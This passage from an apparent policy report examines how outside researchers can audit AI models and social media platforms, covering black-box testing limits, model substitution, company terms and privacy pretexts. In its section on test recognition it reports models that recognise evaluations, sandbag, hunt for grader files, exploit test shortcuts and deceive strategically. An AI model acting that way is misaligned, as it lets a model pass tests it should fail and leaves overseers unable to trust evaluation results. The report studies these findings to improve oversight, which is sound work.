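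OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, whereas Twitter gave users of its free API a week's notice. The longer notice helps researchers finish a study, but it doesn't help anyone replicate the study two years later.

### What queries cannot show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders needed more than queries. At the time, nearly all known outside tests of the leading closed models relied on queries. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of queries can show that there are no others.

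To see how much this matters, suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who runs 10,000 typical conversations has this chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095

That is less than one in ten. If the product handles ten million conversations a day, the same failure happens about 100 times a day. These numbers are invented. A good tester would do better by guessing where the failures are, but the result would then depend on those guesses.

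Someone with the weights can search for failures more systematically. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use the results to guide the search. They can also look for evidence that a failure is unlikely. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A tester with only queries can collect cases where it does or doesn't. A tester with access to the model's activations can try to train a simple program to predict from them whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the program can't predict this, the model is probably not using that information.

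Outsiders who query a model often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if another company can buy the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself does not settle this, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also train a model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem.

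Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see the weights and activations, as well as records such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for developers, so they stood to gain from deeper audits. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyze a large model thoroughly from the inside. One conversation is enough to show that a chatbot can give a fifteen-year-old dangerous advice. The case for deep access is strongest where a tester needs to know why something happened or how likely it is to happen again.

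*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least query access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, work regardless of its internals, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That claim is less convincing now, because some models recognize tests and testers cannot always be sure which model is answering.

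Money also limits what outsiders can learn from queries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested hacking ability. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and an academic who could afford only 10 million would have underestimated the danger.

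Tests can also overestimate what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read the transcripts and discounted the successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

### Models that recognize tests

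If a model behaves well partly because it can tell it is being tested, a good result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Social media has no close parallel. A platform could in principle have treated suspected test accounts differently, but its ranking software did not produce text identifying a possible test, as a language model can.

Apollo Research has tracked how often several companies' models show awareness of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, its chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), put the rate at 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. When researchers suppressed this awareness,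 covert harmful behavior increased.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarizes its findings model by model, without percentages. In September 2025, Apollo found strong test recognition in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In February 2026, it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its summary does not include the reason. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition it had seen.

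Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the playbook, shows what a tester with only queries would miss. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to delete some of its abilities or block its release. A scheming model might have failed on purpose to avoid this. GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on two versions of the test and 99.6 percent on a third task.

But Apollo could also read the model's raw reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of these samples and 0 percent of the comparison samples. Someone who saw only the answers would have been reassured and had no reason to doubt the result. OpenAI says that Apollo and METR have had access to raw reasoning since GPT-5.

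The figures of 20.6 and 52 percent come from different models and tests, so they don't show a trend. Recognizing a test also doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent between settings. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's openly stated suspicions of being tested had little effect on its behavior. Hobbhahn's results suggest a larger effect in some models, so for now testers have to check each model.

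Outsiders can do some of this checking themselves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a free tool that measures how reliably models distinguish transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of real use, and shows which tests are easiest to spot. Our psychologist could use something like it to check whether models recognize her imaginary fifteen-year-old as a test, since the messages may be too tidy to pass for a teenager's. It would be better to base them on real chat logs, if she could get any without invading someone's privacy.

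*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning humans cannot read. In that case, even evaluators with deep access would lose their best evidence. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to examine models' internals as well. Apollo would benefit from a rule granting that access, but its GPT-5.5 result is a good argument for one.

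Outsiders also cannot query a model that the developer has not released. Companies use new models internally before the public sees them, and sometimes the early versions are the most worrying. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo could learn this before release only because Anthropic gave it access, and such access depends on contracts that most researchers will never be offered.

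### Whether the model tested is the model in use

Facebook's academic partners had a similar problem. Through Social Science One, the company gave them data on how users viewed, clicked and shared web links. In September 2021, Facebook disclosed that the American data left out everyone without a detectable political leaning. According to an addendum to Allen's research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2021), that was roughly half of Facebook's US users. The original note had come out only a few weeks earlier.

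Engadget reported that Facebook apologized and blamed a "technical error", which may well be true. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino with finding the error before the company did. He compared the data with a report Facebook had published in August and noticed that they did not match.

While social media researchers have to trust the dataset a platform gives them, AI researchers who use an API have to trust that the provider is running the model it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers could tell if a provider had secretly swapped the advertised model for a cheaper one. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. The researchers trained text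 classifiers to tell the original models' answers from those of the quantized versions, but accuracy was about 50 percent, no better than chance.

They also tried a statistical test that compares two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy. In simplified form, it calculates

difference = similarity within pile A + similarity within pile B − 2 × similarity between A and B

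The test compares how closely answers resemble others in their own set with how closely they resemble those in a second set. If the same model wrote both sets, the difference should be close to zero. The test usually caught less than a fifth of quantized substitutes for smaller models, and it worked better on larger ones. A provider could weaken it by using the substitute for only some requests, or by recognizing well-known test questions and sending those to the genuine model.

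*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a newer test for occasional substitution that allows for legitimate differences in settings. Like the comparison of two piles, it requires a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders can get one if the weights are open. For a closed model, only the developer has one, so outsiders can notice that an API has changed but cannot independently establish what it should be serving.

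The best evidence of actual substitution concerns resellers. OpenAI does not offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran, and its prices are too high for some researchers elsewhere. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to the leading models. The code behind 187 research papers used these services, and 116 of those papers had appeared in peer-reviewed venues.

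Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 models offered by three of these services. Eleven failed a "fingerprint" check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the resellers. The fingerprint check gives only probabilistic evidence, and the three services may not represent the other 14. But some published findings about well-known models probably describe different models. The claim that "anyone can query" is also exaggerated, since many of the researchers who used resellers did so because they could not easily buy access from the developer.

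Nothing in these studies shows a developer secretly swapping its own models. For developers, the more relevant evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it let a few companies test many private versions and publish only the best score. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Publishing the best of N scores produces an advantage even if every version is equally good, because each score contains some luck:

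E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

Here s₁ is the score of one version, and E is the average over many repetitions. To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The two scores were within each other's margin of error, so the gap could be due to luck, and a company could keep the higher score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor that had submitted its own models and felt disadvantaged.

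They also note that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one in the public API. The Verge reported in April 2025 that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. Facebook's academic data was wrong by accident, as far as anyone knows, whereas a company chooses its leaderboard entry. In both cases outsiders could catch the mismatch because they had a second source to check against. An API customer who uses a closed model and has only one official source often can't make that comparison.

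### From open-weight models to closed ones

Researchers who download a model avoid many of these problems, but their findings apply to closed models only if those models are similar enough to the one they studied.

A closed model may be more capable than an open-weight one, especially if the company still uses it only internally. Even equally capable models may have different faults, since developers use different data, training methods and safeguards.

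The work on emergent misalignment gives some idea of what carries over.

| Question about a closed model | Can an open-weight model answer it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can this kind of failure happen? | Yes, as a warning worth checking | Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and in some open-weight models |
| What might cause it inside the model? | It can supply a good hypothesis | Wang and colleagues found persona features in GPT-4o, and Vetter and colleagues found similar ones in four open-weight models |
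| Will a particular attack work? | Sometimes, and a query can confirm it | Casper and colleagues note that some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacks on open models |
| How often does it fail? | No | Misalignment rates varied widely even among leading models given the same prompts |
| What did the company know, and what happened to its users? | No | Only the company's records and its users can show this |

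Our psychologist could use an open-weight model to study why chatbots agree with whatever a distressed teenager says. She might find a feature that makes the model more agreeable, work out which messages activate it, and send those messages to a closed model through its API. If the closed model also became too agreeable, she would have a finding the company could not easily dismiss. She would still not know how many teenagers had received such answers, or whether the company had already run the same experiment.

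## Company terms and researchers' testimony

Our psychologist would have to accept the developer's terms before she could send a closed model messages in the voice of a distressed fifteen-year-old. The terms set out what she may test, when the company may close her account and, if she works as an outside tester, what she may publish. They show what a company has the power to do, but we mostly have to learn from researchers how companies use that power. So far, researchers have told us much more about social media platforms than about AI developers.

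### Seven companies in early 2024

As part of their case for a safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. On access, they checked whether each company offered a public API, access to more than the model's final output, a researcher access program, a bug bounty, or a legal safe harbor. On enforcement, they checked whether it disclosed how it found and dealt with violations, gave users a reason when it acted against them, and let them appeal.

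The companies did poorly on enforcement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their enforcement process, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. No company did all three. Some offered a legal safe harbor, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could deny protection to a critic.

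Even open weights came with conditions. The license for Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model at the time, ended users' right to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. A downloaded copy would still have worked, but a university's lawyers might have barred anyone there from using it.

### The terms in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI does not define unsolicited safety testing, which could mean testing the company's own models uninvited or using them to probe someone else's systems. The policies also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", within limits on training other models. Our psychologist's study could plausibly count as either an evaluation or unsolicited safety testing, so she and OpenAI could classify it differently. It is also unclear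 how the ban fits with the safe harbor for academic safety research that OpenAI announced in 2024.

A researcher would have more trouble with ChatGPT than with the API. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual accounts, require accurate information at registration, so an account for an imaginary teenager would break them. They also forbid extracting output automatically, which rules out a script that sends ChatGPT the same message a thousand times. She would have to run that script through the API, on a less realistic version of the chatbot. Social media platforms hindered researchers with very similar rules against fake accounts and scraping.

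Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent) unless Anthropic has authorized it in advance. The policy exempts some security research that uses Claude, such as looking for flaws in a system the researcher owns, but this exemption doesn't cover research on Claude itself. Approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can get adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programs, but these programs would not suit a study of teenagers.

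*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and sorted the rules into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. Having rules in fewer categories does not necessarily give researchers more freedom, because a vague rule leaves more to the company's interpretation. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, which often included getting around safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit red teaming.

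They also found rules that could restrict psychologists whose work had nothing to do with safeguards. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, and OpenAI restricts them in workplaces and schools. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek limit the impersonation of humans, although psychology experiments often mislead participants and explain afterwards. Google's rules were the hardest to apply because they were spread over several documents, and it was unclear which ones covered which product.

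| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the usage rules exempt safety research? | No, though they allow evaluation and benchmarking | No, though Anthropic can authorize jailbreaking | No, as Davidson and colleagues read them in 2025 |
| Who decides on a suspension? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Can the user appeal? | Yes, to OpenAI | The policy's paragraph on enforcement mentions no appeal, though the company may offer one elsewhere | Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process in 2024 |
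| Which models may a researcher not train on the outputs? | Alternatives to OpenAI's models or services | Any AI model, without authorization | Models that compete with Google's |

The companies have broad discretion to suspend users. OpenAI can close an individual's account if it determines that the person broke the rules or that their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". That wording could cover research that embarrasses the company, though OpenAI probably did not write it with such research in mind. Anthropic can suspend a user merely because it suspects a violation. A user who loses an appeal to OpenAI's support team can go to arbitration, but the company caps its liability at $100 or a year's payments for the service, whichever is greater, which would not compensate a researcher for a ruined study.

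API customers get somewhat better treatment. In the May 2025 version of its contract with them, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to give notice before a suspension and to restore access once the customer had fixed the problem. But that version allowed suspension for any policy violation, while an earlier one, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, had allowed it only for "repeated or material violations". Davidson and colleagues think terms usually become stricter over time. Anthropic made a small change in the other direction. The version of its policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 added warnings to the list of penalties, which had started with throttling, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks revisions.

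Bans on building competing models could also affect researchers, depending on how they are worded. Suppose the psychologist has GPT label thousands of chatbot replies as safe or dangerous and uses the labels to train a classifier. OpenAI's earlier business terms allowed this as long as she did not distribute the classifier, so colleagues could not have used it to check her work. The current policy covers only models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's models or services. Her classifier probably isn't covered, although OpenAI offers its own moderation tools. Anthropic's rule is broader. A researcher would need permission to train a model on Claude's answers, even if the model were used only to test whether it picks up Claude's faults.

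OpenAI's new policy also forbids attempts to extract a model's "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards. Apollo Research needed GPT-5.5's raw reasoning to measure how often it referred to a possible test, and the policy bars outsiders without Apollo's access from trying to extract such reasoning this way.

### What outside testers sign

Outside testers see more than customers do, and in return they give the company more control over what they publish. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with these testers. One excerpt lets them publish their work for noncommercial research or education if OpenAI approves the use in writing beforehand and they disclose no confidential information without written permission.

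The contract's broad definition of confidential information includes the tester's own results, the terms of the contract, and anything produced by a model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. If a tester finds that an early version of a model encourages self-harm, and OpenAI fixes the fault and releases only the later version, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it. Nobody else could reproduce the finding, because the public never had the early version.

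Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts noncommercial research on models that are already public.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both purposes are reasonable, since a tester can accidentally reveal how to defeat a safeguard or misunderstand a system. However, the published clauses do not limit OpenAI to these grounds. They also give it more than a redaction right, which is a contractual power to have information removed from an evaluator's report before publication. Because the report needs OpenAI's approval, OpenAI can block all of it.

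OpenAI points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after OpenAI reviewed them. The reports show that testers do get approval, but outsiders can't tell what the testers changed to get it or whether OpenAI refused other reports. Because the contract terms are confidential, outsiders can compare them across developers only if the developers choose to publish them.

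OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the results. Paying regardless of results removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset the client, as Arthur Andersen had when it audited Enron.

A looser arrangement from December 2024 let safety researchers apply to test upcoming models, including o3-mini, through the API. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research, forbade them to train models on the outputs, and allowed the company to withdraw any feature without notice. Researchers did not have to give OpenAI any feedback. Their access was revocable, meaning that the company could end or narrow it at will. That would matter a great deal to someone planning a two-year study, though perhaps not much for a short test before a launch.

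### Free use and permission to investigate

OpenAI's largest program for academics gives them the model as a tool. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the program will grow to 100,000 researchers through 2027. Applicants must work at a selected university with high research activity and describe their "intended scientific use". Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that each accepted applicant can invite four collaborators from the same institution, and OpenAI counts them towards the 100,000.

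The suggested uses include protein modeling, literature reviews and grant applications. The announcement includes no exemption from the usage policies and no information about how the models work. A mathematician in the program can use GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to look for a proof but has no more right than a paying customer to test whether it gives teenagers dangerous advice.

OpenAI writes that it does not want to decide which scientific problems deserve attention. This is easy to believe when the problems are in genomics or fusion, where the company has little reason to fear the results. In the earlier formula, V is high and p is close to zero for such problems. Sceptics cited by The Next Web suspect that the company also wants to get a generation of scientists used to working inside ChatGPT. Even if they are right, the program would still be useful to scientists, though it would provide little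 evidence about whether OpenAI welcomes scrutiny.

Our psychologist would do better to apply for a smaller program. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, to people studying responsible deployment, risks and effects on society. When the program reopened in February 2025, OpenAI said it was especially interested in researchers with few resources. The credits work only with publicly available models, so they make queries cheaper but don't give researchers deeper access.

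The company's 2026 Safety Fellowship provides much more support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* lists a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. Fellows are expected to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. But they too get API credits without access to internal systems.

Permission to investigate would require promises that free credits don't include. Longpre and colleagues drafted some for companies to adopt. A company would agree not to limit research because it was against the company's interests, to have independent reviewers assess proposals, and to reinstate researchers it had penalized for good-faith work. A researcher who has these promises but pays for her own API use is freer to publish unfavorable findings than one who has unlimited free use without them.

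### What researchers report about platforms

Researchers' experience of social media programs is better documented. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) draws on 180 survey responses, collected through seven professional organizations and several research networks, and on interviews with 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. Of the 19 interviewees, 14 were at universities. Twelve of the 19 worked in the EU, six in the United States and one in Latin America.

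The survey respondents reported 116 applications to platforms, of which 30 had succeeded and 22 had failed. The other 64, or 55 percent, had no decision yet. TikTok had accepted none of its 21 applications and rejected 10. X had accepted 9 of 31 and rejected 9. Meta had accepted 6 of 19 for its Content Library and rejected only one, but 12 were still pending.

The interviews help explain the numbers. X told one researcher that her study of hate speech fell outside the EU's Digital Services Act, and she found no way to contest the decision. A computer scientist found out that Reddit had rejected him only when an employee mentioned at a workshop that the decisions had been made. TikTok turned away researchers at a civil society group and a publicly funded institute because they did not work at universities. The head of a large lab complained that platforms expected a new application for each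 research question, and that negotiating Meta's legal agreement took several weeks and perhaps months.

Researchers still had problems after getting approval. One researcher searched TikTok's API for a politician's videos from a single month and got 10 results. He counted 12 on the politician's page, ran the search again, and got 9.

People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the rejection rates could be too high. The interviews also don't establish that platforms favored friendly researchers. TikTok seems to have selected mostly by employer, and X's reasons for rejecting applicants were too vague to assess. Such vagueness is a problem because a researcher cannot tell whether she was rejected under a badly designed rule or because the company disliked her topic.

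The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, held 11 exploratory interviews with experts on platform data about the difficulties of getting access in their own regions. Eleven interviews can show what kinds of obstacles exist but not how common they are. In 2026 the institute observed that much access to platform data still depends on the owners' permission, because the new laws have gaps and do not apply everywhere.

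### The thinner evidence on AI

The evidence from researchers is weaker for AI developers than for social media platforms. The informal conversations behind Longpre and colleagues' proposal had no sample size or standard set of questions. Davidson and colleagues analyzed only documents and suggested interviewing affected researchers next. We therefore know much more about the rules for AI researchers than about how those rules affect their work.

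The conversations produced some specific claims, including that researchers often waited for someone else to try a kind of test and then copied whatever that person had got away with. Some may have chosen milder attacks, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Many preferred Llama 2, partly because they could run it on their own machines without an account that Meta could close. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who were arguing for a safe harbor, and they are more than two years old.

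Mimizuka and colleagues asked respondents why they had not applied to a platform, so, unlike Longpre and colleagues, they also heard from people who had been put off. Fifteen said they found X's application problematic, almost as many as the 18 who had received a decision from X. A count of rejections would have missed all fifteen. A good survey of AI researchers would include people whether or not they had tested a model, and ask those who had not what, if anything, had stopped them. It would still miss people who never thought of a study because they assumed it was forbidden.

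Terms are also a poor guide to enforcement. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues noted that xAI's rules prohibited sexual images of children, but that users of its chatbot Grok were making such images and little had been done to stop them. A company that neglects a rule for years can still use it against one person later. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, a delay in enforcing a provision does not waive the company's right to enforce it.

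Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. We cannot tell from that total whether any of them belonged to researchers. At such volumes companies depend on software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag accounts and conversations for review. A psychologist posing as an unhappy teenager to study a model's answers about self-harm could be flagged, because such a system would have her messages but not her ethics board's approval. Some researchers could therefore lose their accounts even though no one at the company wanted to silence them.

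We would need to compare suspension rates to tell selective enforcement from accident. Suppose a company suspends 10 of the 200 critics who broke a rule and 5,000 of the 100,000 other users who broke it. Both rates are 5 percent, so there is no sign of retaliation. If it had suspended 100 of the critics, their rate would be 50 percent, and the difference would need explaining. Only the company could supply the real numbers.

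### Why companies vet, and whom they select

Some of OpenAI's testers use "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. It would be reckless to give these models to everyone who claims to be a researcher. OpenAI argues that training another model on its outputs can transfer abilities without the accompanying safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires organizations in the company's special access program to name someone responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

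These reasons justify vetting people who want dangerous versions of a model, but they don't explain why a psychologist should need an invitation to study what a chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old, when any fifteen-year-old with an account can already see its answers. They also don't explain why the developer should do the vetting.

How much the company selects who studies what depends on the level of access. For deep access, the lesson from social media holds almost completely. OpenAI chooses the testers, largely sets the subjects, and approves the publications, although testers choose their own methods in its independent evaluations. For jailbreaking, researchers need the developer's permission or must hope it won't object. The lesson is much weaker for ordinary queries. Anyone in a supported country who can pay for the API can choose a question and start the same day, while applicants to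 Meta's library must fill out a long form and wait weeks.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities and nonprofits approve researchers and give them access through the institutions' own API accounts. This would give developers less control over which researchers get access. They cited the University of Michigan's role in sharing Meta's data as a precedent, but that role has since shrunk. OpenAI's latest usage policies also require its approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, so a university would probably have to ask OpenAI before running such a scheme.

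## Privacy and security reasons for refusing access

Companies that restrict researchers' access usually say they are protecting users' privacy or the security of their systems. These are often good reasons, but a company can also use them to hide other motives. *Privacy Pretexts* (Van Loo, 2022) gives an example from outside technology, in which financial institutions cite customers' privacy when they withhold files from the agency investigating them.

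Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of case they are looking at. The dispute between Facebook and New York University (NYU) is unusually informative because Facebook cited a regulator's order, and the regulator publicly disagreed with the company.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In September 2020, Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate in computer science at NYU, and her colleague Damon McCoy opened the Ad Observatory, a website where journalists and researchers could search Facebook's political ads by state and contest. Some of its data came from Facebook's own tools. The rest came from volunteers who installed Ad Observer, a browser extension that sent the team the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them each ad. These explanations could reveal whom an advertiser was trying to reach, such as married men.

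The team also used the volunteers' data to check Facebook's own archive of political ads. *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021), given to Congress, states that 16,000 volunteers had helped the team show that the archive was missing more than 100,000 ads. Facebook also deliberately left out some kinds of ads, including those from organizations it classed as news publishers.

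*Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) gives Facebook's account of the dispute. The company warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, that it would break Facebook's terms of service. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop, a deadline that fell after the presidential election. According to Morten and colleagues, more than fifty civil society groups asked Facebook to withdraw the demand. Facebook and the researchers negotiated for months.

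On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and several others, including a lead engineer, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*. Clark wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected information about people who had never installed it. He added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", an order that came with its $5 billion settlement with the agency after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

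Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then Facebook had acknowledged that the order did not require the suspensions. Levine was annoyed that the company had cited the order without telling the FTC, a week after Facebook's general counsel had promised timely communication. He hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims", but he did not accuse it of that. He also declined to settle its dispute with the researchers.

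Facebook then argued more narrowly that the order required it to have a privacy program, and that its program did not allow unauthorized scraping. The researchers had therefore broken Facebook's own rule.

It was also unclear whose privacy was at risk. Edelson said that the names Facebook wanted to protect belonged to advertisers, whom anyone could look up in its public ad library. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and consent process twice and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla was not neutral, since Facebook had disabled one of Mozilla's ad tools in 2019, but the code was public, so anyone could repeat the review. In a U.S. Senate (2021) letter, three Democratic senators asked Facebook what evidence it had that the research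 exposed people who had not consented.

In CJR's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, called it "blindingly obvious" that the NYU Ad Observatory project increased Facebook's legal risk. He thought the FTC might have blamed the company if anything had gone wrong with the project's extension. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor who had worked at another regulator, saw no case for liability and pointed out that Facebook could have asked the FTC for guidance. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* sided with Facebook on the central issue but said the company had handled it almost completely wrong.

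The suspensions ended the team's access to the tools that Facebook had approved for research, although volunteers could keep using the extension. The team released a new version of the Ad Observatory in 2022, but WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the ‘black box’ of Facebook* reports that Edelson and McCoy came to rely on a research partner for their data. Facebook later added more detail about the targeting of political ads to its own library, so it evidently could publish some of this information without breaking the FTC order.

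### Five questions to ask about a refusal

The case suggests five questions for anyone trying to judge a company's protective reason.

1. **Does the cited rule require the refusal?** The FTC order did not. A company may reasonably be more careful than the law demands, but then it should defend the decision as its own.
2. **Does the company apply the rule evenly?** Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* accepts Chilson's point about risk but notes that every other outside use of Facebook data carried risk too, including use by approved developers and commercial scrapers. Facebook had also taken a more relaxed view of research in 2018. When a privacy group argued that an earlier FTC order had no exception for researchers, a Facebook privacy officer replied that sharing data with academics complied with it, according to MediaPost's *FTC Urged To Stop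 Facebook From Sharing Data With Researchers*. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the 2018 data was already public, aggregated or stripped of identities.
3. **Did the refusal follow unwelcome findings?** The suspensions did, but Facebook's first warning came before the extension had found anything. The timing therefore fits either explanation.
4. **Did the company offer a narrower safeguard?** Facebook invited the researchers to use its own data on how advertisers had targeted ads in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive than theirs. Edelson objected that it covered only three months and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. The team also could not use data chosen by Facebook to find out what Facebook had left out. Another group, at Princeton, abandoned a Facebook study because the contract was too restrictive, as Input's *Facebook’s restrictive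 research rules sent a Princeton study packing* reports.
5. **Can anyone independent check?** Here they could. Programmers could read the extension's code, and the FTC could interpret its own order.

Facebook's legal reason was wrong, and its privacy reason looks weak because the people it said were exposed seem to have been mostly advertisers. But its lawyers may still have feared another $5 billion penalty and chosen the safest course for the company. The questions can show that a reason doesn't support a decision, but not what the company's managers were thinking.

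### Chat logs

A psychologist can study what a chatbot tells an unhappy fifteen-year-old without seeing anyone's data, by writing the teenager's messages herself. But to find out how chatbots affect real teenagers, she needs real conversations, and preferably a record of how the teenagers fared afterwards. Sharing these raises a more serious version of the privacy problem found in social media research.

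Chat logs are more sensitive than political ads, which are meant for an audience, because people tell chatbots things they would not post anywhere. Removing a teenager's name from her logs would not hide her identity from classmates if she had mentioned her school, her swimming team and her brother's arrest. The logs would also expose her brother, who never agreed to take part. Facebook's complaint that the NYU extension exposed people who had not consented was doubtful, but it would often be true of chat logs.

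Deleted conversations are an even harder case. *Improving Researcher Access to Digital Data* (Vogus, 2022) reports on a workshop at which 29 researchers discussed what they wanted from platforms. Some wanted deleted posts to check whether a platform had removed the right ones, but they worried that access would defeat the purpose of deleting harmful material. A psychologist might learn a lot from the chats that teenagers delete, but how much those chats reveal is also a good reason to refuse her access.

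Companies can share statistics instead of conversations, but even statistics can expose people. Facebook tried to prevent this in Social Science One, its partnership with academics, by using differential privacy. This method adds random noise to the figures so that they reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data:

published count = true count + noise

As a hypothetical example, suppose the noise typically changes a count by about 100 in either direction. If 100,000 teenagers asked for help with homework, the error would be only 0.1 percent. But if 40 teenagers in one town discussed self-harm, the published count could easily be 140, or negative. The noise matters most for small groups and rare events, which are often what a psychologist wants to study. Morten and colleagues cite an analysis that found the noise in Facebook's data added significant statistical bias.

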